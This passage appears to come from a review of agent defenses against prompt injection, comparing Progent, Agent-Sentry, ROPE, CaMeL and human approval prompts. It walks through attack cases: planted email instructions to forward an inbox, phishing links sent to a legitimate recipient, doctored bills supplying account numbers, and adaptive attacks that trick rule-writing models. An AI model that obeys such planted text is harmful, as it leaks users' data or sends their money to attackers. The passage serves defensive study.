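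In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. The rules therefore allow the agent to read the 20 latest emails and to send Slack messages to that account. One of the emails contains planted instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries, but no rule allows it to send email, so the call fails and the agent goes on to post the summary.

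Few people would write new rules for every request, so a language model drafts them and proposes changes as the agent learns more. That model may read the attacker's text, so Progent does not let it add permissions by itself. Let A(P) be the set of calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means that P′ allows only what P already allowed. A solver, a program that settles such logical questions, checks this. An update that limits Slack messages to one recipient passes, but one that adds permission to send email fails and needs approval. On AgentDojo, 6 percent of updates needed approval.

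Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent with GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user, so most of the reduction must have come from the drafted rules. The rules drafted from the user's request alone, without later updates, cut the rate to 2.5 percent.

Narisetty and colleagues repeated part of the test using Qwen2.5-7B both as the agent and to write the rules. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. An adaptive attack, designed to make the rule-writing model grant more permissions, succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. This attack may have been weak, since the wording meant to mislead the rule-writing model probably also made the agent less likely to follow the attacker's instructions. With Progent, the agent completed 27.1 percent of its tasks under attack,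 down from 45.2 percent, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

A more basic limit is that Progent's guarantee covers only the rules as written. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes when writing such policies by hand, and that planted text may loosen the rules during an update. Progent can't catch this loosening if the person responsible for approval accepts every update.

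### Two ways to use provenance

Rules on argument values also can't account for why a value is in the call. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, give the example of a colleague called Lily. In some tasks the user wants to email her. In others the user only wants to delete a calendar event, but an attacker has planted text instructing the agent to email her the attacker's message. A fixed list of approved recipients either includes Lily and allows the attack, or omits her and blocks the genuine emails.

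Their comparison is a little unfair to Progent, because they gave it one set of rules per agent. Shi and colleagues intended the rules to be drafted for each request, and such rules could forbid all email while the agent deletes a calendar event. But even those rules would not help if the user asked the agent to email Lily and the attacker changed the email's contents.

Agent-Sentry learns patterns of normal use from records of earlier runs. A classifier uses the order of the tool calls and the source of each argument to allow the call, block it or, if the result is uncertain, send it to a second check. The second check allows values that have appeared in legitimate runs and now come from a trusted source. A language model that reads the user's request decides the remaining cases. In the Lily attack, that model blocks the call because the user never asked to email anyone.

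Sequeira and Iqbal report that Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3 percent of successful injections and allowed 95.1 percent of legitimate runs on the AgentDojo benchmark and the newer AgentDyn. But they tested that version on the same runs they had fitted it to. When they held back a fifth of the runs for testing, the same design blocked 93.2 percent and allowed 87.1 percent. The version with a trained classifier allowed only 69.1 percent, probably because it was trained on too few legitimate runs.

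Agent-Sentry would also be a poor fit for a fully compromised model, because it relies on the agent's own model to label where each argument came from. Agent-Sentry catches some false labels by checking them against the original text, but Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that it still depends on the model's labeling. They also warn that a realistic fake invoice may get past the final judge.

In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use rules about a value's source instead of asking the model where the value came from. Before deployment, they list every tool that can change something or send data out, along with the arguments that could cause harm. Each of these arguments has a default rule about its source. When a user makes a request, a separate language model, the router, adjusts the rules to fit the task. The router reads the request and trusted account facts but nothing the agent retrieves,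 so planted text can't influence it.

A rule can accept values from up to three kinds of source:

- the user's request and verified identity;
- an authenticated source that the user named, such as emails from Alice's verified address;
- protected parts of the user's own records, such as the log of past payments.

As the agent works, the platform's own data about senders and records determines which texts count as trusted. An email that claims to be from Alice doesn't count unless it came from her address. ROPE then allows a call only if:

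v(p) ∈ Adm(rule(p)), for every sensitive argument p

Here v(p) is the value the agent would use, and Adm(rule(p)) is the set of values the rule allows at that moment. For most rules, this set contains every value that appears as a complete value in an accepted text. The address `ana@office.example` is only part of `joana@office.example`, so a trusted email from Joana would not authorize a message to Ana. The check requires an exact match with any value found in a trusted text, rather than with one string chosen in advance.

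### What ROPE guarantees, and how it performed

Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write can never reach an argument protected by one of these source rules. The proof makes no assumption about the agent's behaviour, so it also covers a fully compromised model. Rewording the planted text may change which calls the agent tries to make, but it doesn't change whether ROPE allows a particular value.

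The guarantee holds only if the platform identifies senders correctly, the list of dangerous tools and arguments is complete, and the protected records stay free of the attacker's values. The last condition could fail during a run if the agent saved an attacker's account number as a payee and later paid it. To prevent this, the check on writing a value into a record must be at least as strict as any later check on using that value.

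On AgentDyn, ROPE reduced the attack success rate against a GPT-4o-mini agent from 49.6 percent with no defense to 0.3 percent. In runs without an attack, it also reduced task completion from 46.7 to 36.7 percent. Other strong defenses reduced task completion much further, to 18.3 percent with DRIFT, 6.7 percent with Progent and zero with CaMeL. The agent completed no tasks with CaMeL because many AgentDyn tasks require it to change its plan after reading something.

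*AutoDojo*'s adaptive attack had almost no effect on ROPE. Several of ROPE's designers also helped create AgentDyn and that attack, so a test by outsiders would be more convincing. The proof is stronger evidence than the benchmark, but only for the tool-call arguments it covers.

The results depend heavily on which model is the router. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8. When they replaced it with Gemini 3 Flash, the attack success rate rose to 5.8 percent because the cheaper model loosened more rules. When they forbade the router from loosening any default, the rate fell to zero with every router they tried, but with the cheaper ones the agent completed only 15.0 to 18.3 percent of tasks.

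### The electricity bill

One of ROPE's failures involved no attacker. A user asked an agent to fetch an electricity bill from the supplier's website and pay it, following the payment instructions in the bill. The agent downloaded the bill and called the payment tool with the account number and amount it found there. ROPE blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill.

AuthorityFlow has the same problem with an invoice from a new plumber. If ROPE took the account number from the invoice, it would also accept a number that an attacker had put there.

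ROPE most often refused legitimate values because they came only from text that an attacker could have written. In 411 task runs without attacks, across both benchmarks and all the models, the agent failed 215 times. ROPE had refused a call in 96 of those failures, and in 83 of the 96 the legitimate value came only from such text. Most of the failures without a refusal also occurred when the agent had no defense.

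Better records would solve much of the problem. If the user had paid this supplier before, the number could come from the payment log. If the supplier signed its bills, ROPE could accept them as an authenticated source once the user named the company. For a first payment to a supplier that doesn't sign its bills, someone has to confirm the number another way, as with the plumber's new account.

### Tracking a value through the model

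Narisetty and colleagues compare prompt injection to an older problem in databases. Programs used to insert a visitor's text directly into a database command, and attackers wrote text that the database ran as part of the command. Developers solved this by setting the structure of the command first and adding the visitor's text afterwards as data, which worked where filters for suspicious text had not. The defenses in the review try something similar for agents, although ordinary language has no grammar that cleanly separates instructions from data.

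The review finds that most of these defenses apply fixed rules when they make a decision, and that some work with existing agents. They are generally better at controlling actions than at preventing leaks of private data. The main criticism is that developers have tested them mostly against fixed sets of attacks rather than adaptive ones. Narisetty and colleagues work for a security company that is building products on this approach.

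It is unclear whether a program can track where the values in a tool call came from without access to the model's reasoning. A monitor that records only tool inputs and outputs can show that the agent read an email and later proposed a payment, but not whether the model took the amount from the email, the user, or a calculation that used both.

CaMeL moves most of the data handling out of the model and into a program, where the interpreter can track each value. ROPE offers a partial solution for agents that developers don't want to rebuild. It checks only whether a value appears in an accepted text, regardless of how the model arrived at it. This works well for values the agent should copy unchanged, such as account numbers and email addresses, but badly for values it has to calculate. If the agent has to pay half of a $120 dinner bill, for example, $60 may not appear anywhere, even if the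 total is in a trusted record.

Neither approach helps when the original label is wrong. Both trust the user's request, even when it includes text pasted from a stranger. Both would have given the highest level of trust to the Imprompter text that the job applicant copied into a chat. Testing is also patchy. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) catalogued benchmarks for tracing what agents do and found none that tests the complete chain of provenance.

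### Harm inside a permitted call

A tool call can have the correct recipient and still send a harmful message. In one of ROPE's test cases, a user asked an agent to summarise an article and send the summary to Alice. The article contained a planted instruction to send Alice a phishing link. The agent sent her the link in one message and the summary in another. ROPE allowed both because the user had named Alice and the body of a message may contain any text.

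Across both benchmarks and all the models, 51 of the fixed attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 21 of them, including this one, the harm was in content that the agent sent to a legitimate recipient. In another 23, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply to the user, which involved no tool call. In the remaining seven, as with a doctored electricity bill, the user had relied on text that the attacker could edit to supply a sensitive value.

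Removing unfamiliar links, as Microsoft does in some products, would have protected Alice. It would not help if the attacker wanted to show her a false statement, such as a wrong safety reading or a made-up quotation. To catch that, a monitor would need correct information to compare the statement against, and that information may be in a document the attacker can edit.

An attacker can also misuse values that pass every check. If a business has 30 saved payees, planted text might persuade its agent to pay the wrong one. The attacker can't have money sent to a new account this way, so a thief gains nothing unless one of the 30 is an accomplice, but the business still has to get its money back. Shi and colleagues exclude similar attacks, which steer an agent towards one product among several valid choices, because each purchase is within the agent's permissions.

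### Asking a person

People can judge some things that fixed rules can't, such as whether a report makes sense. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* simulates a human reviewer who catches 90 percent of bad calls at first and fewer as the number of requests grows. Asking this reviewer about only the most dangerous actions didn't improve security, because the task-bound monitor had already blocked them. Also asking about milder actions once the agent had read untrusted text reduced the compromised model's attack success rate from 23.1 to 8.7 percent. The reviewer had to answer about 0.57 requests per ordinary task.

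With the same reviewer but no monitor, the compromised model caused severe damage in every run, mostly because it could make repeated requests. Someone who misses 10 percent of bad requests has about an 88 percent chance of approving at least one of 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰), even without getting tired. When the runtime refused every request after the first in each run, severe damage fell to 17.3 percent of runs. The size of these effects depends on a formula for human attention that the researchers assumed rather than measured.

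User reports suggest that approval fatigue is a problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt lacked the information needed for an informed choice, for example because it showed a command but not the files the command would change. Some reports belong to both groups. These figures cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't measure how often people approve a harmful call.

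A long history of approvals is weak evidence that someone trusts an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes some repeated approvals to habit, tiredness or pressure to finish. One person refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and could not tell whether it was still complying with the refusal. The study suggests that the approval prompt should show whether an action can be undone.

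For an altered argument, the prompt must also help the user recognise the wrong value. A runtime that tracks provenance could show that the plumber's account number comes from today's email and differs from the saved one, so the user knows what to check and can call the plumber. This would help less with the electricity bill, because there is no saved number to compare.

The approval also has to apply to the exact call the user saw, as it does when a user signs a payment in AP2. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends tying each review to the exact action and having the prompt describe the combined result of the steps so far. Suppose an agent copies salaries into a planning document and later asks to share it with a contractor. Sharing a planning document sounds harmless, so the user will probably agree unless the prompt mentions the salaries.
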